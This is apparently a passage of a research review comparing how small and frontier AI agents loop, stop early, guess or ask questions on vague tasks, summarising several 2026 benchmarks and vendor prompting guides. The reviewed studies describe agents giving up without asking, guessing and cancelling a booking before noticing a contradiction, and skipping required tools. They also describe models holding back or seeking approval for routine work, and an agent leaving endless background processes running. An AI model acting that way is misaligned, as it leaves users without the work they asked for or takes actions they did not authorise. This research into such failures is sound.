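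Every run also had a time and token budget, and the study didn't check whether agents stopped more often as the budget ran low. A low budget is very unlikely to explain the run that ended after 65 seconds, since the average run took 92 steps.

### Quitting over missing information without asking

A vague task gives an agent another reason to stop. In the transcript, the agent meets a gap or an unexpected result and ends the run without asking a question, although it could have. The main study comparing agents that are allowed to ask questions with agents that are not is *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It varies the quality of the instructions, but none of the seven models it tests is small.

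The researchers started with 350 tasks that at least two of three reference models had solved. In 200 of them, the agent works in an operating system or a database, where it can list files or look up a table's columns. In the other 150, it calls online services and sees only their documentation and replies. A language model then rewrote the instructions to introduce four kinds of fault.

The loss from a fault is 1 − (score with the fault ÷ score without it). GPT-5.2, for example, scored 91.0 percent on the original operating-system and database tasks and 46.3 percent when a detail was missing, a loss of 49 percent. These are the average losses when agents could not ask questions:

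| Fault | Example | Loss, systems the agent can inspect | Loss, online services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | A remark about tech stocks precedes a question about medals | 43.4% | 17.7% |
| Premise | The question mentions a film festival that doesn't exist | 40.9% | 33.8% |
| Parameter | The question asks how often Brazil scored but omits the date of the game | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| Expression | "The past moon cycle" replaces "the last month" | 45.5% | 6.8% |

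These averages were calculated from the seven models' individual results, and some differ from those printed in the paper. The largest difference is for expression faults in online services, where the paper gives 12.6 percent because it counts three models' improvements as losses.

The losses don't show that agents quit, because the instructions were meant to be impossible to complete without clarification, and even a perfect agent would have failed many of them. The intention and premise faults also add distractions and false assumptions, which go beyond vagueness. Parameter faults come closest to the missing details in the sales request.

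In a second set of runs, agents could question a simulated user who knew the original task. This table shows the average change in success, in percentage points:

| Fault | Systems the agent can inspect | Online services |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | +8.8 | −18.2 |
| Premise | +9.5 | −15.9 |
| Parameter | +19.1 | −21.6 |
| Expression | +15.4 | −25.1 |

The paper gives two conflicting sets of success rates for GPT-5.2 without questions on the inspectable systems. The main comparison and the detailed results both list 50, 58, 46 and 49 percent for the four faults, in the order above, while a third table lists 26, 37, 22 and 32 percent. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The averages here use the detailed results. GPT-5.2 improved with questions whichever set is used, so the conflict affects only the size of the benefit.

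Bao and colleagues attribute the benefit to the agent being able to relate the user's answers to what it can see. If the user gives the date of Brazil's game, for example, the agent can look up that date in the table. The gain was largest for parameter faults, where a single answer can supply what is missing. Success also varied with the user's manner, averaging 57 percent across the tests with an evasive simulated user and 67 percent with a methodical one.

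When an agent uses online services, it can't look inside the system to check an answer, and it must write each call in a strict format. Bao and colleagues suggest that the extra conversation from asking questions distracts the model from this format. In one pair of runs, the agent that wasn't allowed to ask questions wrote a valid call and retrieved an article's details. When the same model was allowed to ask, it repeatedly left out quotation marks and wrote mismatched brackets, so the harness could not parse its calls.

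Success in online services rose in 7 of the 28 combinations of model and fault, although the paper describes the drop as universal. Nearly all of the drop came from three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 40–64 percent, depending on the fault, to 2–5 percent; Llama 4 fell from 54–68 to 2–7 percent; and Qwen3 fell from 46–75 to 18–37 percent. The other four models lost about 1 percentage point on average.

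Success rates close to zero suggest that the new instructions broke the way some models write tool calls, not that asking questions is generally harmful. The study did not include runs with clear instructions and permission to ask, which could have tested this.

### Case 1572

As a second explanation, Bao and colleagues suggest that permission to ask makes agents more likely to give up. They compare two runs of case 1572, a task with at least two parts. In the run without permission to ask, the first service returned "No result found", but the agent moved on to the second part and completed the task.

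In the run where the agent was allowed to ask the user questions, it got the same empty result. It immediately chose an option called "give_up_and_restart", without asking the user anything or trying the second part. Bao and colleagues conclude that being able to ask may lead a model to treat an ordinary error as a problem that only the user can solve.

A single pair of runs can't establish this, because the same model may act differently on a second attempt at an identical task. The paper doesn't report how many runs ended this way. When Llama 4 could ask, its failed service runs averaged between 0.6 and 1.1 rounds, depending on the fault, compared with 1.8 for failed runs on the original tasks. Runs this short could mean that the model gave up quickly, or that badly formatted calls ended them.

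The software-repair tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that giving agents an option to ask for help does not necessarily make many of them quit. However, their agents could inspect files and run commands, and Drift-Bench also found that asking helped in that kind of environment. It is still unclear whether the option encourages agents to quit when they work with online services.

Drift-Bench's other results suggest that agents often guess when a request has a false premise or a missing detail. On operating-system and database tasks with risky tools, agents avoided acting before clarifying the request in only about 29 percent of such cases. In one run where the agent was not allowed to ask questions, a user wanted a database column updated with a "sensible" value from related rows. DeepSeek-V3 wrote "This is ambiguous", then copied a value from one row to another because both listed the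 same number of games played.

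## Looping and early stopping in small and large models compared

Agents built on small models loop more often than those built on frontier models, although frontier agents loop too. The link between model size and early stopping is less clear. In the studies that compare them, small and large agents got the same instructions, so the results can't show whether vague tasks widen the difference between them.

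### Failures on the same terminal tasks

Suvarna and colleagues ran three open models on two sets of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, such as configuring a system or fixing a code repository. Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion parameters, and Tmax-9B is the same model with further training for this kind of work. GLM-5.2, the frontier model in the comparison, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. The researchers had GPT-5 read a sample of failed runs and identify the kinds of failure in each.

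Repeating steps, breaking explicit instructions and checking results too weakly were among the most frequent failures in all three models. Each appeared in a larger share of the small models' failed runs than of GLM-5.2's. The models differed little in how often they carried on after the task was finished or clearly hopeless. In the main harness, at most 2.8 percent of failed runs contained a loop that began after the agent reached its context limit. The judge also looked for early stopping, but the paper draws no conclusion about how it varied with model size.

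These shares cover only failed runs, so they understate the difference between the models per attempt. On the easier set of tasks, Qwen3.5-9B failed 58 percent of its attempts and GLM-5.2 failed 27 percent. If 30 percent of each model's failed runs went on too long, that would be 17 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts and 8 percent of GLM-5.2's. Successful runs may also contain repetition, but the judge didn't read them.

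Many of the small models' failures were on tasks they could solve in other attempts. Tmax-9B solved 55 percent of the easier tasks in an average attempt and 84 percent at least once in 32 attempts. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 73 and 92 percent.

### Recognising and predicting success

To stop at the right time, an agent has to recognise whether its work is correct. Suvarna and colleagues tested this by giving each model the logs of 32 attempts at a task, all made by Qwen3.5-9B. The model scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and the researchers selected the highest-scoring one.

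On the easier set, picking an attempt at random would succeed 42.0 percent of the time. A perfect judge would reach 85.0 percent, because some tasks had no successful attempt to find. If a model's picks succeed *s* percent of the time, its share of the possible gain is

(s − 42.0) / (85.0 − 42.0).

GLM-5.2's picks succeeded 64.6 percent of the time, capturing 53 percent of the possible gain. The researchers also asked each model, before it acted, to estimate its chance of success from the task description alone, and all three overestimated it.

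| | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gain, easier tasks | 28% | 31% | 53% |
| Share of possible gain, harder tasks | 41% | 45% | 65% |
| Overestimate of own success, easier tasks | 38 points | 22 points | 13 points |
| Overestimate of own success, harder tasks | 41 points | 24 points | 15 points |

On one of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of its 32 attempts but labeled 31 of them successful. When it tried to pick out the successful attempt, it was right 3 percent of the time, no better than chance, while GLM-5.2 identified it every time from the same logs. On another task, both models predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

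An agent that makes the same error during a run would mistake failed work for finished work and stop early. It might also finish without realising it and keep checking. Both are inferences, because the models in this test read completed logs and couldn't run any checks. An agent that overestimates its chances also has less reason to ask for help.

Factors other than size also matter. The two small models are the same size, but Tmax-9B, which had further training, had a much smaller overestimate. It was hardly any better at recognising success.

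### Loop rates within model families

GLM-5.2 and the two Qwen-based models come from different companies, so comparing them mixes the effect of size with other differences. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 and several Gemini models on programming puzzles that an agent solves by calling functions. They counted even one repeated call with an unchanged result as a loop.

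The researchers gave the model either its full transcript or a version in which the harness had replaced older steps with a summary.

| Model | Tasks with a loop, full transcript | Tasks with a loop, older steps summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
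| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

With the full transcript, the Qwen3 models show no steady trend between 8 and 32 billion parameters. This differs from mathematics problems, where larger models in a family looped less, and from Gumaan's tests, where larger models copied failed calls less strongly. With summaries, the Qwen3 rates do fall with size. Smaller models may therefore depend more on seeing the exact record of what they have done. (The Qwen3 and Gemini columns for summaries are not comparable with each other, because the harness began summarising at 4,096 tokens for Qwen3 and at 1,400 for Gemini.)

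In another test, Chen and colleagues took 300 points at which Qwen3-8B was about to act and deleted the record of its most recent completed call from its input. The model then repeated that call in 48.8 percent of samples, compared with 3.3 percent when the record was left in. This fits Gumaan's finding that a record made small models less likely to repeat moves they already favoured, although it made them more likely to repeat mistakes they would rarely have made themselves.

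Every model that Chen and colleagues compared failed more often on tasks where it looped. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 percent of the tasks on which it looped and 12 percent of the others. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85 and 68 percent. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so these figures don't show how many more tasks an agent would complete if it didn't loop.

These results also depend on counting only exact repeats. When Qwen3-8B read its full transcript, near-repeats, such as the same call with one argument slightly changed, were more common on tasks it solved than on tasks it failed. A broader definition of looping may therefore count useful exploration as looping.

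### Agents that both repeat themselves and give up

Looping and giving up can occur in the same model. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,514 tasks that required finding and combining data from files, databases, documents and the web. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash gave up in about 15 percent of runs, reporting that no relevant data existed. They also repeated an identical action in 28 to 29 percent of runs.

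By the time these two models gave up, they had taken three times as many actions as the strongest models took in a typical run, and they had usually looked in every kind of source the task needed. At least one of the strongest models solved 80 percent of the tasks these two models abandoned.

GPT-5.5 answered without using any tool on 54 percent of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 24 percent, although they were instructed to compute answers from the data. Across all the models, answers given without tools were right 7 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for answers that followed some investigation. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra used tools in almost every run and rarely gave up.

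Most makers of these models don't publish parameter counts, so the study compares weaker and stronger agents rather than small and large ones. GPT-5.5 was more than twice as accurate when it used tools, which suggests that it skipped them out of habit rather than for lack of ability. Fei and colleagues' counts of premature endings also varied widely among large models in a single harness.

### One company's comparison of two large models

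*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, by the engineer armincat (2026), describes a loop in everyday use during a randomised test at the software company Funnel. The company assigned each new task in its internal data system at random to either GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8.

GLM-5.2 took 7.8 seconds per model call and Opus 4.8 took 18.1. But GLM-5.2 made 19 tool calls per task on average, compared with 11 for Opus 4.8, and took 14 percent longer to complete a task.

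GLM-5.2 sent the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, it was trying to get more rows from a tool that always showed a preview of only 20. Every call succeeded, so a harness that counts repeated errors would not have stopped it. The OpenHands rule, which checks for identical results, probably would have.

Some of the system's saved instructions also named tables and fields that didn't exist, and some tool descriptions were ambiguous. Opus 4.8 handled most of these problems. It is rare for faulty information and a loop to occur in the same system, as they did here, but armincat doesn't say that the wrong table names caused the loops. In the preview case, the more likely cause is that the agent wasn't told it was seeing a preview.

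This is one company's experience, and the article doesn't give the number of tasks or the share that looped. Neither model is small. GLM-5.2, which repeated steps less than the 9-billion-parameter models in the terminal tests, was the one that got stuck here. The engineer saw similar tendencies in Kimi K2.6 and in Qwen3.8 27B, a much smaller model that used tools about twice as aggressively as GLM-5.2.

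### Documented loops in frontier models

In several loops, frontier models return to an answer they have already reached. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, employees who tried the model before its release complained that it kept reconsidering its answers and rechecking ones it had already verified, especially at settings that allow more reasoning. Outside testers complained that it sometimes did less than they had asked. Anthropic gives no rates for either complaint.

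Anthropic measured indecision during training by counting transcripts in which the model settled on an answer and then reversed itself at least ten times. The share of such transcripts never exceeded 4 percent for Opus 5, but it exceeded 10 percent early in the training of Opus 4.8. In one transcript, Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and switched between them 30 times before committing to one. A question with two defensible answers resembles a vague task because nothing in its text can settle which answer is right. But this is a single example, and Anthropic didn't compare ambiguous problems with clear ones.

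*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, describes a similar failure in agents and calls it a "runaway loop". After an exhaustive search finds nothing, the model can't establish that there is nothing to find, so it reopens a settled conclusion and starts again. Each call is of ordinary length, and at first only the number of calls grows. A vague task could cause the same kind of loop if the missing detail isn't in any file the agent can search, although the report doesn't make that comparison.

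The harness can contribute to such loops. Sourati and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. The model normally needed five to seven calls to answer. When the harness replaced its transcript with a short working memory after every step, GPT-5.5 recorded the same answer by its ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions verifying it.

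A harness can also make a frontier model give up. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, took four calls to answer correctly whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. In another setup, a planner divided the work among several agents, and a verifier checked their results. The verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" because it didn't cover fraud alone, and after 41 calls the system reported that the question was unanswerable.

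Sometimes the model stops but leaves a loop running. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a researcher asked an agent running Kimi K2.5 to write the time of its last check to a file and monitor whether the file went out of date. The agent started two background programs that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. The request was harmless, but the researcher hadn't specified when the monitoring should end. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, by contrast, developers had written the endless loops into their own code.

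These cases show that frontier models can loop, but apart from Anthropic's training figures they don't show how often.

### What existing studies of vagueness measure

No published experiment seems to vary both model size and the vagueness of agents' tasks while counting loops and early stops. Li and Gu varied model size and question completeness together, but they used single questions and no tools.

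*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and the other six leave the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. "Context" includes which inputs to use and how to submit the result. Five large models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, and each run was limited to 300 seconds.

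| Version | Completed | Timed out | Average turns | Median tokens (thousands) | Tokens exceeded by the longest tenth of runs (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 3.9% | 7.2 | 74 | 195 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 4.5% | 7.8 | 91 | 257 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 6.2% | 7.0 | 58 | 289 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 9.5% | 10.0 | 110 | 401 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 7.1% | 9.3 | 103 | 374 |
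| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 4.2% | 8.1 | 84 | 252 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 8.5 | 88 | 283 |

When the goal was missing, the typical run became shorter and the longest runs became longer. Nearly all runs in the shorter half ended without completing the task, as did 82 percent of the longest tenth. Early stopping and looping would produce this pattern, but so would sensible behavior, since some agents ended by asking for the goal and others may have searched for it. Huang and colleagues scored every run against the original goal, which an agent often couldn't have known.

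In a closer analysis of its actions in the Codex harness, GLM-5.3 left out the task's required final step in 3.6 percent of runs with complete instructions and in 71.7 percent of runs with a missing goal. This is strong evidence that missing information leaves work unfinished, but the figure doesn't separate agents that asked for clarification from agents that quit. The main results also don't count repeated calls.

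The study includes two pairs of models, each pair from the same maker, which provide limited evidence about the effect of size. Success means completing the task without breaking the original restrictions. On average over the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro each kept about 30 percent of the success rate they had with complete instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna kept about 16 percent and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol about 20 percent. The lighter models therefore lost about as much of their success rate as the heavier ones, or slightly more. All four are far too large for a consumer device, so the result may not extend to small models.

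Two other studies each measure part of what is missing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 kinds of server-management task, each worded in 32 ways. It examines how often agents ask, refuse, defer or end without an informative reply, but its research questions don't cover loops, and none of its models is small. Sourati and colleagues had language models label which questions were underspecified. Dividing the work among several agents helped accuracy less, or hurt it more, on those questions than on others, with a difference of 3 to 9 percentage points. They report repetition and giving up for each group of models, but their main results don't break these down by vagueness.

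### An experiment that would fill the gap

The experiment would use several sizes of one model family, to limit differences other than size, and at least one frontier model. Developers often train a family's smaller models on the larger ones' responses, so the experiment would still not fully separate the effects of size and training. All the models would run in the same harness with the same sampling settings.

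The tasks should be ones that the smallest model usually finishes when given complete instructions. Each task would need versions missing a detail that the agent can look up and versions missing one that only the user knows. To rule out difficulty as the cause, the researchers would also need harder tasks with complete instructions, on which the smallest model succeeds about as rarely as on the vague ones.

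Loops should have one fixed definition, such as three calls in a row with the same arguments and the same result. A person or a judge model would sort the endings into finished work, questions, justified refusals, early stops and runs that hit a limit. In half of the runs, the agent should be able to ask questions and get answers, because an agent that can't ask has fewer good ways to end a run.

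The main result would be the difference between two differences. If V is the loop rate on vague tasks and C the rate on complete ones, the extra effect of vagueness on the small model is

(V_small − C_small) − (V_large − C_large).

Suppose vagueness raises the small model's loop rate from 20 to 35 percent and the large model's from 5 to 8 percent. The two rates grow by similar factors, 1.75 and 1.6, although the small model's increase is 12 percentage points larger (15 versus 3). A small model that loops more on all tasks will also tend to show a larger increase in points, so the 12-point difference may not reflect a special weakness of small models. The researchers should therefore report all four rates.

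With 300 independent runs for each of the four rates, the standard error of the 12-point difference would be about 4 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 100 runs each, it would be about 7 points, and the result would be unclear. Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so the real study would need more than 300 runs per rate. Huang and colleagues collected 2,880 runs for each version of their tasks, so collecting enough is feasible.

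## What frontier models do with vague tasks

Frontier models often ask for clarification when a task is vague, but they also often guess, and sometimes they stop without explaining why. The studies in this section varied how complete the instructions were, so they show how vagueness affects frontier models. They tested no small models, so they can't show whether those react differently. None of the studies counted loops.

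### Removing a detail and checking whether it mattered

Pu and colleagues built LHAW, their set of 285 incomplete tasks, from three existing benchmarks. Agents use a range of online tools in MCP-Atlas, do office work at a simulated software company in TheAgentCompany, and fix real software bugs in SWE-Bench Pro.

A language model first lists the separate pieces of information in a complete task. It gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how much a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability measures how easily the agent could recover the right one. The best candidates for removal have a high

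priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The required name of an output file gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 because the agent can't discover it, while the name of an input file gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 because the agent can look it up.

The model then rewrites the task without one or two of these pieces. It can misjudge which pieces matter. In one payroll task, it deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but the request still included a file with a "Total Earnings" column, so an agent could easily work out what to do.

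The researchers therefore ran agents several times on each rewritten task and compared the end states, meaning which checkpoints each run passed and failed. They classed the missing detail as critical if every run failed, variable if at least one run succeeded but the end states differed, and harmless if all runs reached the same successful end state.

Deleting a detail sometimes turns the task into a different but complete one, so every run ends in the same "wrong" state. For example, deleting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users. The researchers use a judge model to identify these cases, then drop them.

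For the office tasks, this process classed 146 of the 233 rewritten versions as critical, 54 as variable, 15 as harmless and 18 as new tasks. The released set contains 121 critical, 94 variable and 70 harmless versions across the three benchmarks. The researchers chose this mix, so an agent's overall score doesn't show how often missing details cause failures in everyday use.

The labels also depend on which model attempts the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 percent of the "critical" bug-fixing tasks without help, while GPT-5.2 solved none.

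### Success with and without questions

In a second set of runs, agents could use a tool to question a simulated user, who knew the original task and answered only questions about the missing details. The table shows MCP-Atlas results as pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Complete task | Detail missing | Detail missing, can ask | Runs in which it asked |
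|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Three models score 100 percent on the complete tasks because the researchers kept only tasks that all three had solved. (Another table in the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro 77 percent with questions instead of 72. The paper's count of runs with questions also implies lower rates of asking, from 44 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 93 percent for GPT-5.2.)

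Asking questions helped mainly when the missing detail mattered. With questions, Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 14 to 70 percent on critical versions, but only from 73 to 77 percent on variable ones and from 90 to 100 percent on harmless ones. It still failed 30 percent of the critical versions, even though the user could have supplied the missing detail. Poor questions may be part of the reason. According to a judge model, the most common fault was packing several questions into one, and agents asked too little in 26 percent of all runs with questions and in 48 percent of those that failed.

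GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in more than 80 percent of runs on each of the three benchmarks. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73 percent of runs on MCP-Atlas and 79 percent on office tasks, but in only 11 percent on bug fixing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked on bug fixing.

An agent fixing a bug can often find the missing detail in the code. Without asking questions, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 79 percent of these tasks, the highest rate of the models tested. But being able to ask raised its success on the critical ones only from 45 to 48 percent, while GPT-5.2 rose from 0 to 71 percent. Sonnet 4.5 apparently guessed in many cases where a question would have helped.

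Frequent questions can also be wasteful. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 percentage points on MCP-Atlas, but Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 runs and GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480.

How often a model asks questions also depends on its instructions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as in a live session and waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details. It passed 65 percent of checkpoints with the first prompt and 56 percent with the second.

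Newer models have since replaced all five models in this study, so its rates describe the frontier models of late 2025, not those of December 2026.

### Why vague wording can do more harm than deletion

All 285 released tasks have details deleted. In a side test by Pu and colleagues on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6 percent of the tasks when the detail was deleted, 27.5 percent when a generic phrase replaced it, and 19.2 percent when a vague phrase replaced it.

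In one of these tasks, the agent has to color the header cells of a spreadsheet sky blue, with an exact color code, and center every value horizontally. The version with deletions calls for a color change without specifying the color, and its instruction to "make sure all cell values are in their cells" is odd enough to suggest that something is missing. The vague version calls for "a specific shade of blue" and the generic one for "an appropriate color", and both read like complete sentences.

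This fits Pu and colleagues' explanation that vague wording can lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions. In the sales request from the first section, "the team" implies that there is one obvious team. An agent that finds a group called "regional sales" in the address book may assume that this is the team and stop looking.

The test measured success, not whether the agent noticed the gap, so this explanation is a guess. The guess doesn't obviously explain why generic phrases did almost as little harm as deletions. The 233 versions also came from only 13 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could account for much of the difference. Comparing how often agents ask about each kind of wording would be a better test.

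### Scoring tasks in pairs

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, each with one task that the agent should do and one that it should not. The two differ in a single change to the request, the tools or the data. In the second task, the agent passes only if it explicitly declines or asks for clarification. Including both kinds of task avoids rewarding agents that question everything or never stop to ask.

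An agent scores a point only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly. One that always acts gets every first task right and every second task wrong, so its paired score is 0, although its average over all tasks is 50 percent. One that always refuses also scores 0. If an agent ignores the content and acts at random with probability *p*, its chance of getting both tasks right is

p × (1 − p),

which is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half. To score higher, an agent has to tell the two tasks apart.

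The researchers ran each of 17 models once on every task, in 42 simulated environments. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, they checked the log for the action and had GPT-5.4 judge the agent's closing message. For tasks that only ask for information, they used only GPT-5.4's judgment.

| Model | Did the task when it should | Held back when it should | Both tasks in the pair |
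|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired score, and Opus 4.7's was almost the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro more often acted when it should have held back, while Opus 4.7 more often failed to do a task it should have done. Gemini 3 Flash did more of the clear tasks than either, so it would have ranked above both on a benchmark that tested only those. An agent that fails a clear task may have been unable to do it, rather than refusing needlessly.

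Only two of the eight scenarios involve vague requests. The average paired score was 51 percent when the request lacked a detail and 39 percent when it described the action ambiguously. When a model did the clear version correctly, it held back on only 63 percent of the requests with a missing detail and 48 percent of the ambiguous ones. These four averages were calculated from the 17 models' individual results. The lower scores for ambiguous requests fit LHAW's finding about vague wording, though the two studies used different tasks. Each scenario has only 30 to 39 pairs, so one model's score in one scenario has a standard error of about 9 points.

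The risk of doing something permanent didn't make models noticeably more careful. They held back correctly in 58.5 percent of cases when the task would change something and in 61.8 percent when the user asked only for information. In one task with contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the existing flight before they noticed the contradiction.

An agent fails the second task if it picks a sensible reading, states it and goes ahead, even if some users would prefer this to a question. The paired scores therefore measure restraint better than they measure overall usefulness.

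Some model families got better at holding back between generations, and others got worse. Scores for holding back rose by 13 points for the Claude models and 22 points for the Gemini models. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at doing tasks but worse at holding back. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and these trends give little basis for predicting their successors' scores.

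### When an answer is still useful

An agent that asks too late may already have done the wrong work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of late clarification on 84 of LHAW's tasks. It supplied the missing detail in a user message at a chosen point partway through the task, without letting the agent ask for it. The message might say, for example, that the file should be in a different format.

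The researchers counted the average number of actions each model needed on the complete tasks, then delivered the message after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of that number. They also ran the complete tasks and the incomplete ones with no message, for more than 6,000 runs in total. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash ran on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 only on MCP-Atlas.

This table shows pass@3 for missing goals (what to produce) and missing inputs (which data to use). It omits office tasks because agents solved few of them even with complete instructions.

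| When the detail arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, bug fixing | Input, bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal after 10 percent of the usual number of actions did almost as well as agents that knew it from the start. After 30 percent, most of the benefit was gone. These results come from 18 combinations of model and task. Agents solved 14 of them when told the goal at 10 percent and 9 when told at 30 percent. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually with delay.

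Gulati and colleagues expected the goal to matter earliest because it shapes nearly everything an agent does, while the choice of input affects only the steps that use the data. They express this as an upper limit on the value of an answer at time *t*:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where V(0) is its value at the start and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing detail. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

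Bug fixing doesn't fit this argument well. Agents that never learned the goal scored 37 points lower (46 instead of 83), but learning it after 90 percent of the usual actions still recovered 25 of those points, about two-thirds. By the formula, at most a third of the earlier actions could have depended on the goal, which conflicts with the idea that nearly all of them do. One likely reason is that an agent can usually undo a change to code. Another is that some models normally fixed a bug in a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

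The detailed results don't consistently support the abstract's conclusion that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On MCP-Atlas, the success rate was 25 percent with late information about inputs and 33 percent with none, a difference of only about two combinations out of 28. In bug fixing, late information about goals, inputs and constraints was always better than none.

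Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on seven office tasks in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, with its first question about halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In LHAW, the same three models asked in 87, 79 and 32 percent of runs, respectively, on tasks from the same office benchmark. These large differences suggest that how often a model asks depends as much on the test setup as on the model.

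The researchers conclude that none of the three models asks at the best time. That is plausible for questions about goals, but the evidence that goals must be clarified early comes from MCP-Atlas, while the models asked their questions on office tasks. On office tasks, agents succeeded 8 to 12 percent of the time when they were given the goal partway through and 12 percent when they never received it, so the study can't show that late questions did any harm there. Asking more questions didn't bring more success either. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 percent of sessions and Sonnet 4.5 in 11 percent.

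### OpenAI's advice from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

The best available evidence on the newest models is what their developers tell customers. It shows which behaviors the developers have noticed, but not how common those behaviors are.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Users often want this in a conversation, but in an unattended run it leaves the task unfinished, as in the runs that stopped at the end of a stage.

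Since GPT-5, OpenAI has been writing prompts to prevent this kind of stop. Its *gpt 5 for coding cheatsheet* includes a sample prompt that tells the model to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it afterwards instead of asking the user to confirm it. The stated reason is that the model can always adjust later, which is true of most changes to code but not of an email sent to the wrong team.

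OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 may end long tasks before reaching a complete solution. Its suggested prompt tells the model to be "extremely biased for action" and to go ahead when an instruction is somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI evidently didn't intend this rule for every kind of gap in a request, since the guide's restaurant-booking example tells the model to ask for a missing name or time rather than guess.

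Later advice relies more on judgement and limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends rules for deciding when to ask or keep going, instead of words such as "always" and "never". OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as capable of being proactive and persistent, and *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to define which actions need approval and to tell the model which ambiguities are important enough to ask about. However, repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make the model seek approval for safe, routine steps.

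The current prompts for GPT-6.2 tell the model to take any authorised next step itself, and to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. It should stop to ask if the scope changes significantly, if it is blocked, if the user has to make a decision, or before an irreversible action. OpenAI also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The timing study suggests that this could help because an agent that can keep working while it waits for an answer has less reason to put off asking about the goal.

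### Claude models that stop early or do too much

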